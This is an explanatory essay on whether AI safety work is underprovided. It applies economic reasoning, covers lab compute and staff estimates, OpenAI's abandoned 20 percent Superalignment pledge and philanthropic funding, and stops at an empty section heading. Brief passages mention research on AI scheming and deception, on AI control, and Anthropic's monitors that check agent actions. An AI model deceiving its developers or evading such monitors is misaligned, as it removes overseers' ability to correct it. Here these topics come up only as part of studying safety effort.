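# Is too little being done on AI safety? Estimating the gap between actual effort and the social optimum

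## What does it mean for AI safety to be underprovided?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The harms range from a chatbot's bad advice to catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Much of the work happens inside the few companies, usually called labs, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Labs test models for dangerous abilities before release, train them to refuse dangerous requests and study how to control systems more capable than today's. Governments, universities and charities also fund such work. The term "safety effort" covers the money, staff time, computing power ("compute") and calendar time that all this work uses.

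Economists call something underprovided when people supply less of it than would be best for society as a whole. They usually define what is best by imagining a social planner, a decision-maker who counts the costs and benefits to everyone. The amount of safety effort this planner would choose is the social optimum, and underprovision is the amount by which actual effort falls short of it. Actual effort can in principle be measured, but the optimum has to be calculated, and most of the disagreement is about that calculation.

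### Who pays and who benefits

The reason to expect a shortfall is that AI has many externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people other than the one who decides. A factory that dumps waste in a river, for example, saves money while harming the people downstream. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this problem among the market failures in AI, noting that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms from AI fall on third parties. Its example is a system that people use to make fake intimate images, where the victims may never have been customers of anyone involved.

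Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October 2026 illustrates the private costs of AI risk. About 30 percent of the filing, some 69,800 words, deals with risks, including catastrophic ones. But *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) points out that every harm appears there as a possible cost to Anthropic. The filing therefore shows which losses a company has to count when it answers to shareholders and which it can leave out. It would be unfair to read this as indifference, since a prospectus is meant to inform investors.

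Safety is also, in part, a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from benefiting. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes the safety of AI systems this way and draws the usual conclusion that each developer is tempted to free-ride, benefiting from others' safety work without contributing. The temptation is stronger for research, since if one lab works out how to detect deception in a model and publishes the method, its rivals get it for free. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that safety research combines such spillovers with large upfront costs, which is the standard case for public research grants. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) adds that the benefits of caution are spread thinly over many people, while the burden falls on whoever slows down. So everyone can agree that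 more safety would be good and still supply too little of it, a point *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes about free-riding in general.

This argument does not apply equally to all kinds of safety. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* concedes that free-riding depends on how customers respond. A bank will pay extra for a chatbot that doesn't insult its clients, so a lab recovers the cost of preventing insults, much as it would for any other improvement in product quality. The argument is strongest where the harm falls on people with no connection to the lab or its customers, or where the damage would exceed the lab's assets, since the lab would not bear the excess.

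### The marginal rule

The planner would keep adding units of safety effort as long as the next one is worth at least what it costs, counting the benefits and costs to everyone. Economists call this next unit the marginal unit.

Suppose a unit of safety effort costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points, say from 1 percent to 0.99 percent. The unit is worth $100 million to society (0.01 percent of $1 trillion), so the planner buys it. Now suppose the owners of the lab making the decision would bear 5 percent of the loss, or $50 billion, and everybody else would bear the other $950 billion. The same unit is worth only $5 million to the lab, which is less than it costs, so the lab doesn't buy it. This can happen even if nobody at the lab is reckless or wrong about the risk.

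The easy fixes tend to come first, so suppose each further unit cuts the risk by half as much as the one before. For comparison, also consider a lab that would bear a quarter of the loss.

| Unit (each costs $10 million) | Cut in the chance of disaster (percentage points) | Worth to society | Worth to a lab that bears 5% | Worth to a lab that bears 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | $100 million | $5 million | $25 million |
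| 2 | 0.005 | $50 million | $2.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 3 | 0.0025 | $25 million | $1.3 million | $6.3 million |
| 4 | 0.00125 | $12.5 million | $0.6 million | $3.1 million |
| 5 | 0.000625 | $6.3 million | $0.3 million | $1.6 million |

The planner buys four units and stops, because the fifth costs more than it is worth. The lab that bears 5 percent of the harm buys none. The lab that bears 25 percent buys two, which is half the optimum, although it counts only a quarter of the benefit. The size of the shortfall therefore depends both on how much of the harm falls on other people and on how quickly the returns to safety effort diminish.

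Published models share the same basic structure. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), which is about the quality of tests of AI capabilities, assumes that a private producer captures a fraction of the social value of its investment. If that fraction is below one, and each further unit adds less value and costs more, the producer invests less than a social planner would. This result is hard to dispute, but it mostly restates the definition of the problem in symbols. The proof does not establish the size of the fraction, which is the open question. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) writes the planner's rule for a whole country as an equation. It requires that the last dollar of consumption people give up should buy a reduction in extinction risk worth just as much to them.

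A planner might respond to an externality by using less AI as well as by spending more on making it safe. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that chooses how much AI to deploy and how much to spend on defending it. If an accident costs outsiders *e* times what it costs the firm, the planner's problem is the firm's own problem with the loss multiplied by 1 + *e*. For a lab that bears 5 percent of the loss, *e* is 19 and the multiplier is 20. Once losses are large, the best level of defensive spending per unit of AI deployed grows roughly with the square root of the loss, so it is about four and a half times as high when the loss is 20 times as large. The planner also deploys less AI than the firm does, and sometimes none at all where the firm would still deploy some.

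The planner has to count the downsides of safety effort as carefully as the benefits. If a lab holds a model back for three months of testing, the people who would have used it lose three months of whatever good it does. After counting such losses, the planner could conclude that more safety effort isn't justified.

### Putting a money value on deaths

Most of the loss in a catastrophe valued at, say, $1 trillion comes from deaths. The usual way to put a dollar value on deaths is the value of a statistical life. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page of the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the standard derivation. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay 100,000 × $100 = $10 million, and the risk reduction would prevent one death among them on average. At $10 million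 per death, a disaster that kills 100,000 people is a $1 trillion loss, not counting damaged property.

Besides asking people, economists look at the extra pay that workers demand for riskier jobs, or at what people spend on smoke detectors and safety options in cars. The estimates vary. The EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, to be adjusted to the year of the analysis, while the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), since updated, gives $14.2 million for 2025. Ten million is a convenient round number, though low by the department's estimate. But according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026), the EPA has stopped putting a money value on avoided deaths in its rules on fine particles and ozone, saying its past estimates were too uncertain.

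In Resources' *Rethinking the value of a statistical life*, the economist Alan Krupnick explains that the term, which can mislead people, means "the value of reducing your risk of death by a little bit." Nobody in the group of 100,000 has agreed to die for $10 million, or said what they would pay to rescue a particular person from certain death. The risk from AI may not be that small. EPA rules typically change a person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. A 1 percent risk of death from AI, spread over ten years, is at the top of that range, and multiplying it by $10 million gives $100,000 per person, which is Jones's starting point. A 10 percent risk gives $1 million per person, which most people don't have, so the result no longer describes what they could pay. The method also counts only people now alive, so if extinction is bad partly because it prevents future generations, that loss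 has to be counted separately.

### Too little by whose standard?

People who say that labs do too little on safety can mean at least two things, because there are three levels of effort to compare: what one lab would choose alone, what all labs would choose jointly, and what a planner for all of society would choose.

Suppose the example has three labs, and a disaster caused by any of them would cost each of them 5 percent of the $1 trillion through lost trust, lawsuits and new regulation. Such shared losses are plausible. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing warns investors about a serious incident at any leading AI developer, even one that Anthropic's own models had no part in. A lab deciding alone still values the first unit at $5 million and buys nothing. Together, the three labs bear 15 percent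 of the loss, so if they decide jointly, they value the first unit at $15 million and buy it. They value the second at $7.5 million and stop at one unit, while the planner buys four.

In this example, a perfect agreement among the labs closes a quarter of the gap. Much of the writing on AI races is about how competition affects safety. For example, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models labs dividing resources between speed and safety. But even if the competition ended, the labs would still not take the other 85 percent of the loss into account.

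The lone lab's level is not always the lowest of the three. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. Chatbot errors cost the agencies money, and both the supplier and the agencies can pay for training that makes errors rarer. Tsoy finds that the competing firms spend *more* on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer costly errors can sell more, but some of those sales come from its rivals, whose losses it ignores and an industry deciding jointly would count. With three firms selling fairly similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical), the formulas imply that a cut in error costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to the firm that makes it as to the industry as a whole. In that case the firms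 even spend slightly more than is best for profits and consumers taken together.

The supplier, the party that corresponds to a lab, may by contrast invest too little in safety training. Its training helps every agency at once, but it bargains over fees with each one separately and recovers only part of what the training is worth to them.

We can learn little about catastrophes directly from this result, because Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and studies everyday errors whose losses fall on the firm that uses the model. The main welfare measure also leaves out direct harm to consumers. But the result does show that leaving safety decisions to private companies does not by itself mean there is too little safety. That depends on who bears the loss and which kind of safety is at issue.

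### Why a small share proves little

The share of its resources that a lab spends on safety can't show whether it spends too little, although public arguments often treat a small share as proof. The lab may well be spending too little, but that depends on whether the next unit of safety work would be worth more than it costs, and the share reflects only the units already bought and the lab's total resources. A lab with a budget of $20 billion that buys exactly the four worthwhile units in the example spends the optimal amount, which is 0.2 percent of its budget. Another lab could spend a third of its budget and still fall short, if the next $10 million would do $50 million worth of good. A high total return doesn't show that a lab should spend more, either. The four units together cost $40 million and are worth $187.5 million, but the fifth is worth less than it costs.

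Safety's share of effort can also differ depending on whether people measure effort in money, staff, compute or testing time.

Compute has become a popular measure because labs can log it. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed it as one of three public measures of AI development in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work used about 6 percent of the company's AI research and development compute during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic cautioned that this share does not show how much safety work it does overall, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a leading model, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The caveat is convenient for Anthropic, but it is also true,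 since ten people reading through a model's answers use almost no compute.

Safety's share of a lab's staff can therefore look much better than its share of the lab's compute. Whether the difference matters depends on what the safety researchers lack. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that AI researchers in general need compute to test their ideas, and that compute is wasted without ideas worth testing. A low compute share is a warning sign if a lab's safety team is waiting for compute, but harmless if the team has all it can use.

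The share of a lab's spending that goes to safety can fall while the amount grows. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If such spending grows fourfold a year, a lab could halve the share going to safety every year and still double the amount.

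Each of these measures also needs a line between safety work and capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to draw one for a possible limit on capability research and concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They chose to count doubtful cases as capability research and to treat work that uses little compute as negligible. These choices are sensible for limiting the speed of AI progress, but a measure of safety effort based on them would miss the ten people reading answers, because their work uses little compute.

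Unlike other kinds of safety effort, testing time barely shows up in a budget. Holding back a finished model for another month may cost little in salaries or compute but a lot in lost sales, and some problems only appear if testers have long enough to look. A lab can hire more safety staff and shorten its testing period in the same year.

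## How much safety work do the leading labs do?

The leading labs publish far more about what their models can do than about how much of their effort goes to safety. The public evidence consists mainly of one lab's compute figure for a single week, some rough staff counts, and a study that sorted the labs' publications by title. Another source is the history of OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give a fifth of its compute to one kind of safety research.

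### One week at Anthropic

The most precise of these figures is Anthropic's 6 percent, published on 17 September 2026. It is a share of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D) from 13 to 20 July, excluding the compute used to run Claude, its AI model, for customers.

Anthropic also defined safety work narrowly. According to IT之家, it excluded work that advances both safety and capabilities, and the separate compute for its safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content). Anthropic calls the estimate conservative for these reasons, and both exclusions do lower the share.

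The figure could still be too high, because Anthropic did the sorting itself and had an interest in the result. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor numbers like this one. According to IT之家, it also describes the measures as prototypes and says that comparing labs would require common methods and independent checks.

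Anthropic intended the number for tracking how fast AI is developing. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company released its measurements days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to slow down together. Anthropic chose compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Counting mixed work as capability work suits that purpose, but it leaves work that reduces risk out of the measure of safety effort.

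News reports disagree about what a second figure in the same release, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 gives it as safety's share of the compute for R&D that AI itself carries out, which would be twice safety's share of Anthropic's R&D overall. EconoTimes gives it as the share of all R&D compute used for such AI-driven work, so it would not measure safety work at all. It would be a mistake to quote 12 percent as a safety share until this is resolved.

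Safety's share of R&D compute in a single week is also a poor guide to its share over a year. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of R&D compute a week, of which 50 go to one big training run and 6 to safety. When the run ends, the lab switches those 50 units to serving customers. The safety team still uses 6 units, but its share of R&D compute has doubled to 12 percent.

Anthropic also can't be taken as representative of the industry. People who left OpenAI founded it with safety as its stated purpose, and a lab that expected to look bad would have less reason to publish such a number. Most other labs would probably score lower under the same rules, but this is only a guess.

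Compute should become a better measure of safety effort as AI takes over more of the research. If AI agents, rather than people, read through a model's answers, that work shows up in the compute logs. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

### What the accounts show

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its stock market listing, allows a comparison between the 6 percent and the company's total spending. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.286 billion. The compute and infrastructure expense includes safety research but doesn't list it separately.

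US accounting rules require companies to report research and development spending but have no category for AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) lists ten main takeaways, and a safety budget is not among them. One takeaway is that Anthropic is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal company. If he is right, the filing is poor evidence of how much Anthropic spends on safety, since the company had a reason not to dwell on the subject.

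The filing does say that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty allows them to spend money on safety that doesn't pay for itself, but it sets no minimum amount.

We can make a rough conversion of the 6 percent into dollars. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, so R&D took about 60 percent of the total. If the same split held in the first half of 2026, and if the week in July was typical, safety research used about $320 million of compute in those six months:

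$8.945 billion × 0.60 × 0.06 ≈ $0.32 billion

That is 3.6 percent of the compute and infrastructure expense, or 2 percent of revenue. Because sales are growing so fast, the split has probably shifted towards customers since 2025, which would make the true amount smaller. But the calculation leaves out salaries, safety classifiers and all the mixed work.

Epoch AI has made similar breakdowns for two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026.

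| Spending, in millions of dollars | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The breakdown has no safety category for any of the three companies. The Anthropic column is the least reliable, because Epoch AI built it from press reports of the company's projections and calls it somewhat speculative. But the table does show how much the labs differ in size. If Anthropic had spent 6 percent of its 2025 R&D compute budget on safety, that would have been $246 million, more than MiniMax's entire R&D compute bill, which was about $190 million when scaled up to a full year.

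OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the big Chinese labs do not appear to have published figures comparable to Anthropic's for the share of compute, money or staff they devote to safety. Google and Meta report research spending as company-wide totals, which combine AI safety with work on phones, headsets and advertising. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that every leading lab regularly report how it divides its compute and that outside auditors check the reports.

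### Counting people

Staff counts are even rougher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a March column, estimates that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner seats perhaps 300. Olson presents this as a rough estimate, and we can't work out from it whether there are 200 people or 400, or which labs they work for. Olson also says investment in safety roles looks like a rounding error beside the money that goes into making the systems more powerful.

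Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of AI at least as capable as humans, and that about 16 remained. These figures are his recollection, and they cover only people concerned with long-term risks, not staff who dealt with problems such as everyday misuse of ChatGPT.

On the rough conversion above, Anthropic's safety research used compute at a rate of about $650 million a year. Even if all 300 people in Olson's estimate worked at Anthropic, that would be more than $2 million of compute per person per year. So either the estimate misses many people who do safety work or Anthropic's safety researchers have a lot of compute, and probably both are true. A lab's safety work also involves engineers who build tests, security staff, and researchers who spend two days a week on it, most of whom are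 missed by a count of people with "safety" or "alignment" in their job title.

The public figures therefore don't settle whether the labs' safety teams are short of compute or short of people.

### Sorting publications

Publications are the one kind of output that outsiders can count. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected every item on the research pages of three labs: 59 blog posts from OpenAI since 2016, 86 from Anthropic since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose index starts in 2023. One of Google's Gemini models estimated from the titles how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted items as safety research if they were more likely than not to be about safety, then fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share changed over time.

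Safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, who concluded that the company's reputation for safety comes mostly from its work around 2023. Finke also concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic might rank equally on recent output alone.

Finke also warned against reading much into comparisons between the labs. Finke counted every publication equally, although a post on a company's front page is very different from an entry in an index of papers. OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for blog posts than Anthropic does. The share at Anthropic could also fall without any cut in safety research, because the people who build its products have started to publish more. The statistical uncertainty is large too. The ranges for the three labs overlap or nearly do, even though Finke used 90 percent intervals,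 which are narrower than the usual 95 percent.

Readers found further problems when Finke posted *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* on a discussion forum. One pointed out that the study had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which has many of the company's safety posts. Finke agreed that this called for a second version. The omission could explain much of the fall if Anthropic moved its safety posts to that blog over the years.

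Another commenter objected that labs rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, because it would help their rivals, but many of them publish safety research freely. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science, which lowers safety's share of its publications but isn't evidence of how it develops Gemini. People want to know safety's share of the work on the most advanced language models, and most of that work never appears in public. Even with more data, publication counts will therefore tend to overstate this share, by an amount that differs from lab to lab.

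I would give the study some weight as evidence of whether safety effort at OpenAI rose or fell, because the same blog covers the whole period and was highly selective throughout. It is very weak evidence of how much safety work any lab does.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. At the time this was the most concrete promise about safety resources that any leading lab had made.

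The promise was smaller than it sounds, because "to date" fixed the amount at a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while its total compute kept growing. If the total tripled every year, the promised amount would equal 6.7 percent of OpenAI's compute after one year, 2.2 percent after two and 0.7 percent after three. So by the summer of 2026, a lab that had kept such a promise in full could have been giving this work a smaller share of its compute than the 3.6 percent roughly estimated for Anthropic.

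OpenAI reportedly did not deliver even that. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team's compute had never come close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. According to the same report, nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent in each of four years, or very little for three years and most of it in the last. This makes it hard to say exactly when OpenAI broke the promise, but repeatedly refusing the team's requests is hard to reconcile with any sensible reading of it.

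By then Sutskever and Leike had left, and Leike had written publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. This did not necessarily reduce safety research, since researchers who sit next to the people training a model may get more done than a separate team. But it removed the one part of the company whose compute outsiders could have asked about. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly promised a fixed share of its compute to safety research again.

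### What counts as safety work

Every figure so far depends on what its source counted as safety work. That category is hard to define because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product.

Training a model to follow instructions is one example of mixed work. In the best-known method, people compare pairs of answers, and the lab trains the model to produce answers like the ones they preferred. Researchers who worried about AI pursuing the wrong goals helped develop it, since a model that does what people ask is safer than one that doesn't. When OpenAI applied the method to its GPT-3 model in 2022, people preferred the answers of a version trained this way to those of a version more than a hundred times larger that lacked this training. The method then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Under Anthropic's rule for mixed work, a project like this would count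 as capability research today, although it addresses one of the oldest problems in AI safety.

Security is also hard to classify, because it benefits both the public and the lab. Guarding a model's weights, the numbers that a lab produces in training and that anyone would need to run a copy, keeps criminals and hostile governments from using the model without safeguards. It also protects the lab's most valuable trade secret, so a company that cared nothing for outsiders would still spend heavily on it. Security therefore belongs in the total if the aim is to know how well protected the public is, but most of it doesn't if the aim is to know how much a lab does beyond its own interest.

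Misuse filters and monitoring use compute whenever customers use a model, so the total can change a great deal depending on whether they count as safety work. IT之家 reports that one of Anthropic's systems checks AI agents' actions before they happen. Over more than a billion decisions in August, it blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. All this checking involves very few people, so it would barely show up in a staff count. It is also arguably not research, which is one reason to leave it out of an R&D figure.

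Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model as it produces an answer. It might let researchers catch a model planning to deceive people even when its answers look fine. But suppose an interpretability team finds out why a model invents legal citations, and the lab uses the result to fix the problem. The model is now more honest, and law firms will pay more for it. The project counts as safety work if the lab classifies projects by their purpose, but as at least partly capability research if it classifies them by their effects, which it may not know until the project is over.

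*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) classifies compute by its effects. It counts compute as capability compute if it improves capabilities at all, even if the same work also improves safety. In its made-up example of what a lab might disclose, 64 of every 100 units of compute go to capability R&D, 4 to R&D with minimal benefits for capabilities, and 4 to classifiers that check for misuse. The rest serves customers or sits idle. We add the assumption, which is not in the paper, that a quarter of the capability R&D (16 units) also makes models safer.

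| What counts as safety | Units | Share of R&D and classifier compute (72 units) | Share of all compute (100 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only R&D with minimal capability benefits | 4 | 6% | 4% |
| The same, plus misuse classifiers | 8 | 11% | 8% |
| The same, plus mixed R&D | 24 | 33% | 24% |

The lab does the same work in every row, but a critic could truthfully say that it spends 4 percent of its compute on safety, and its press office could truthfully say 33 percent.

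A safety share below 4 percent is also defensible. Westover and Sheffield point out that the simplest way to stop labs from passing off capability research as something else would be to count all their work as capability research, which would put the safety share at zero. They reject this, partly because they want labs to be free to use their remaining compute on safety. A commenter on Finke's study also reached zero, arguing that nothing the labs call safety work could prevent a superhuman AI from killing everyone. That argument is about whether the work succeeds, so it belongs in an estimate of how much risk each unit of effort removes. Otherwise, a failed safety project would count as no effort.

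There is a good argument for judging underprovision by a narrow definition of safety work. If the externality argument is right, the shortfall is largest in work that customers won't pay for, such as research on whether a future model might deceive its developers, and a narrow count comes closer to measuring such work. But it leaves out mixed work, which also lowers the risk, so a planner would count that work when deciding how much more to buy. Estimates of actual effort and of the optimum have to use the same definition. Comparing a lab's 4 percent on a narrow definition with an ideal of 30 percent on a broad one would show a huge gap, partly because the definition changed.

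If regulators or the public start to reward a high safety share, labs will also have a reason to describe mixed projects as safety projects, which they could do without lying. Dean and Larsen suggest that labs publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the non-capability category, picked at random and weighted by compute, so that outsiders can judge the labels. With further auditing measures, they think the error in such disclosures could stay at about 6 percent even if labs tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to detect a lab secretly using half its compute for capability research. But if the error is 6 percent of all the compute a lab uses, it is larger than the entire narrow safety share in their example.

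## How much safety work is done outside the labs?

Universities, non-profit groups and government institutes also work on AI safety, and charitable foundations pay for a good part of it. A social planner would count this work along with the labs' own, because if a charity has already paid for a useful test, society gains little when a lab pays for it again. Many of these groups are more open about their budgets than the labs are, but adding up the figures is difficult because the same person or dollar often appears in several of them.

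### Papers

A tracker published in 2026 covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. It used a language model to sort each of the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019, by title and abstract, into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Safety papers made up 4.2 percent of the total, but their share rose steeply over the period.

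| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

In 2024 a group of prominent researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, wrote that an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, a figure that still circulates. It covers AI publications in general, so it isn't strictly comparable with a count at three selective conferences. But the tracker's share for 2023 falls inside that range, and its share for 2026 is well above it. As a current figure for leading machine learning research, 1 to 3 percent is probably too low by a factor of three or more.

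Most of the growth came from people outside the established safety organisations. The tracker searched the first page and acknowledgments of each safety paper for a list of known safety groups, training programmes and funders, and a language model checked every match. It found a connection in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. So about 800 of the roughly 945 additional papers a year, or 85 percent, had no visible tie to the established safety organisations. The true percentage is somewhat lower, since the search misses groups that aren't on the list and credits that appear only in an appendix.

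The free-rider problem that discourages companies from doing safety research doesn't discourage academics in the same way, because they earn a reputation by publishing methods that everyone can use. But academics choose topics that conferences will accept. The largest topics in the tracker are interpretability (657 papers), training models to behave as intended (457), resistance to inputs designed to fool a model (298) and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). Only 34 papers are about scheming and deception by AI, and 9 are about AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. Those two topics make up less than 2 percent of the 2,328 safety papers, although they are close to the work that customers are least likely to pay for. The paper counts understate work on both topics, because researchers publish much of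 it as reports and blog posts.

Some papers are also hard to classify. Interpretability, the biggest safety topic, is closely related to explainability, which the tracker puts in a different class. And as safety becomes more fashionable, researchers have a reason to mention it in abstracts for work they would have done anyway. This relabelling may explain some of the increase from 0.3 to 8.3 percent, but the increase is too large for it to explain most of it.

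These numbers include the labs' own work. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Together that is at most 232 papers, or 10 percent of the total, since some papers may have authors from more than one of these labs. A separate count of the labs' publications could include these papers again.

### People

The most detailed headcount, from 2025, lists 68 active organisations doing technical safety research, with about 620 full-time staff, and 45 working on policy, governance or advocacy, with about 490. The total of roughly 1,100 compares with about 400 in a 2022 estimate by the same author. There does not seem to be a full update for 2026.

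About 110 of the 1,100 people work at labs: 55 in technical work at Anthropic and OpenAI, 35 at Google DeepMind and Meta, and about 20 in governance at OpenAI and DeepMind. Adding the 1,100 to the labs' own staff would count these people twice, and subtracting them first leaves about 1,000.

That figure is probably too low even for dedicated safety organisations. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that it had about 18 technical staff rather than the 10 listed. The UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff but is listed with 50, though some of that difference may be due to later hiring. Other errors inflate the figure. The list includes Apart Research twice. It also lists 25 people at a Cambridge centre, though someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was about the most serious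 risks from AI.

A bigger omission is the researchers who work on safety at organisations without "safety" in their name. The 2026 conference papers give a rough idea of how many there are. If each of the 800 or so papers from outside the known safety groups took one person-year, they represent 800 full-time researchers, or about 1,250 once NeurIPS is included. Training fellowships expected to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, which adds another 500 to 600 person-years if a typical fellowship lasts three months. Altogether, 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents outside the labs seems plausible for 2026. The lower end assumes that the 2025 count of staff at dedicated organisations is nearly right, and the upper end assumes that the true number is twice as high.

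### Philanthropic money

Philanthropic funding has grown much faster than the number of researchers. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The funder was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

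Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders across the field, with figures updated to 1 November. The funders' totals add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

Safety groups will spend less than the $1.85 billion in 2026, mainly because a commitment can cover several years. Coefficient Giving is granting Epoch AI $68 million over three years and Redwood Research, which studies AI control, more than $70 million over two. The recipients also need time to hire. The number of technical safety staff grew by about 21 percent a year between 2010 and 2025, while funding is set to triple in a single year. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

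Some of the money also appears in more than one row. Moskovitz, for example, is providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety and makes small grants, so the same dollar can count both when BlueDot receives it and when BlueDot grants it.

Several rows are little more than informed guesses. Manifund extrapolated its $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation from more than $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalising in June. By November the foundation had not published a list of these grants. The foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and its programme includes protection against biological threats and AI's effects on young people. Its grants aren't part of OpenAI's research budget, but they would be counted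 twice if OpenAI reported them as its own contribution to safety. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of individual grants, also relies on best guesses for funders that don't report their donations, and AI assigned most of its labels for each grant's purpose.

The table leaves out small donors, most public research grants and the chipmaker Nvidia. In October, Nvidia promised computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years for safety and security research in the UK.

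More than half of the world's expected philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2026 comes from Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by one couple. Their decisions can change the total by hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so recent growth is a weak guide to future spending.

### Government institutes

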